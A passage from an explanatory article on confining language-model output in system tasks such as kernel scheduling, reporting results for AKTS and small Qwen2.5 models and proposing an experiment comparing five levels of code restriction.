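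They then tried the system on a server that was answering requests to a language model while eight other jobs competed for the same four processor cores. One scheduler favoured the requests and the other favoured the background jobs:

| | Median wait for the first output during a burst | Background work, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Always favour requests | 225.8 milliseconds | 91 per cent |
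| Always favour background jobs | 358.0 milliseconds | 100 per cent |
| Switch between them | 229.0 milliseconds | 97 per cent |

Switching was clearly the best compromise, but the choices came from an oracle, a controller given the timing of the bursts in advance, rather than from a model. The result is therefore an upper limit on what a model could achieve.

The models that Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh tested separately were far from that limit. A version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters gave an invalid answer in 16 of 48 decisions, including "0.3" when the options were 0 and 1. With a stronger prompt, it and two larger versions always gave a valid number. But each model gave the same number whether the load was high or low, so it was right exactly half the time. The largest had only three billion parameters. A more capable model might well do better, though it would probably take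 longer to decide.

AKTS cannot respond to a workload that none of its schedulers suits, and a valid number can still select the wrong scheduler. Somebody still has to write each scheduler and get it past the verifier, but they do so earlier, when a rejection does less harm. Being limited to existing schedulers may be acceptable where a good library exists, since SchedCP also got its largest gains by choosing from existing schedulers.

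### The missing experiment

These results can't be combined into a single estimate of the loss because the baselines differ. MorphSched was compared with the Linux default, ToolPro with a series of separate calls, and AKTS with a fixed scheduler. Most of the systems also gave the model better tools or feedback along with the restrictions, which could hide a loss. Vulcan comes closest to a direct comparison. Its restricted language beat unrestricted search on one task and fell about 7 per cent short on another.

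Comparing a restricted interpreter with ordinary Python would cover only two levels of restriction. A fuller experiment would keep the model, tasks and host functions the same across five, and allow the same number of repairs at each:

1. Ordinary Python in a confined process
2. A restricted Python interpreter, such as Monty
3. WebAssembly with one host function
4. A small language, such as Anvil
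5. A choice from a list of finished programs

The tasks would have to be possible at every level, which favours decisions that come down to a number, such as a heater setting or the next job to run. The researchers should record acceptance and success separately, because success is the product of two shares. Here is an invented example:

```
success = share accepted × share of accepted programs that do the job

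Unrestricted:   1.00 × 0.80 = 0.80
Restricted:     0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63
```

The restrictions lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points, from 80% to 63%. If the 90% of programs that were accepted had succeeded as often as unrestricted ones, the success rate would have been 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or 72%. Rejection therefore accounts for 8 points of the loss, and the lower success rate of accepted programs accounts for the other 9. A more tolerant verifier could recover the 8 points, but recovering the other 9 would require better feedback or a better language. Running time should be reported in a separate column, since interpretation alone can make a program five to ten times slower.

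Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger models would show whether the loss shrinks as models improve. If it falls towards zero, the weaker models hadn't learned the rules. If it stays the same even for the strongest models, that would suggest the language lacks something the task needs, just as Anvil has no way to store past temperatures, and a better model wouldn't help.
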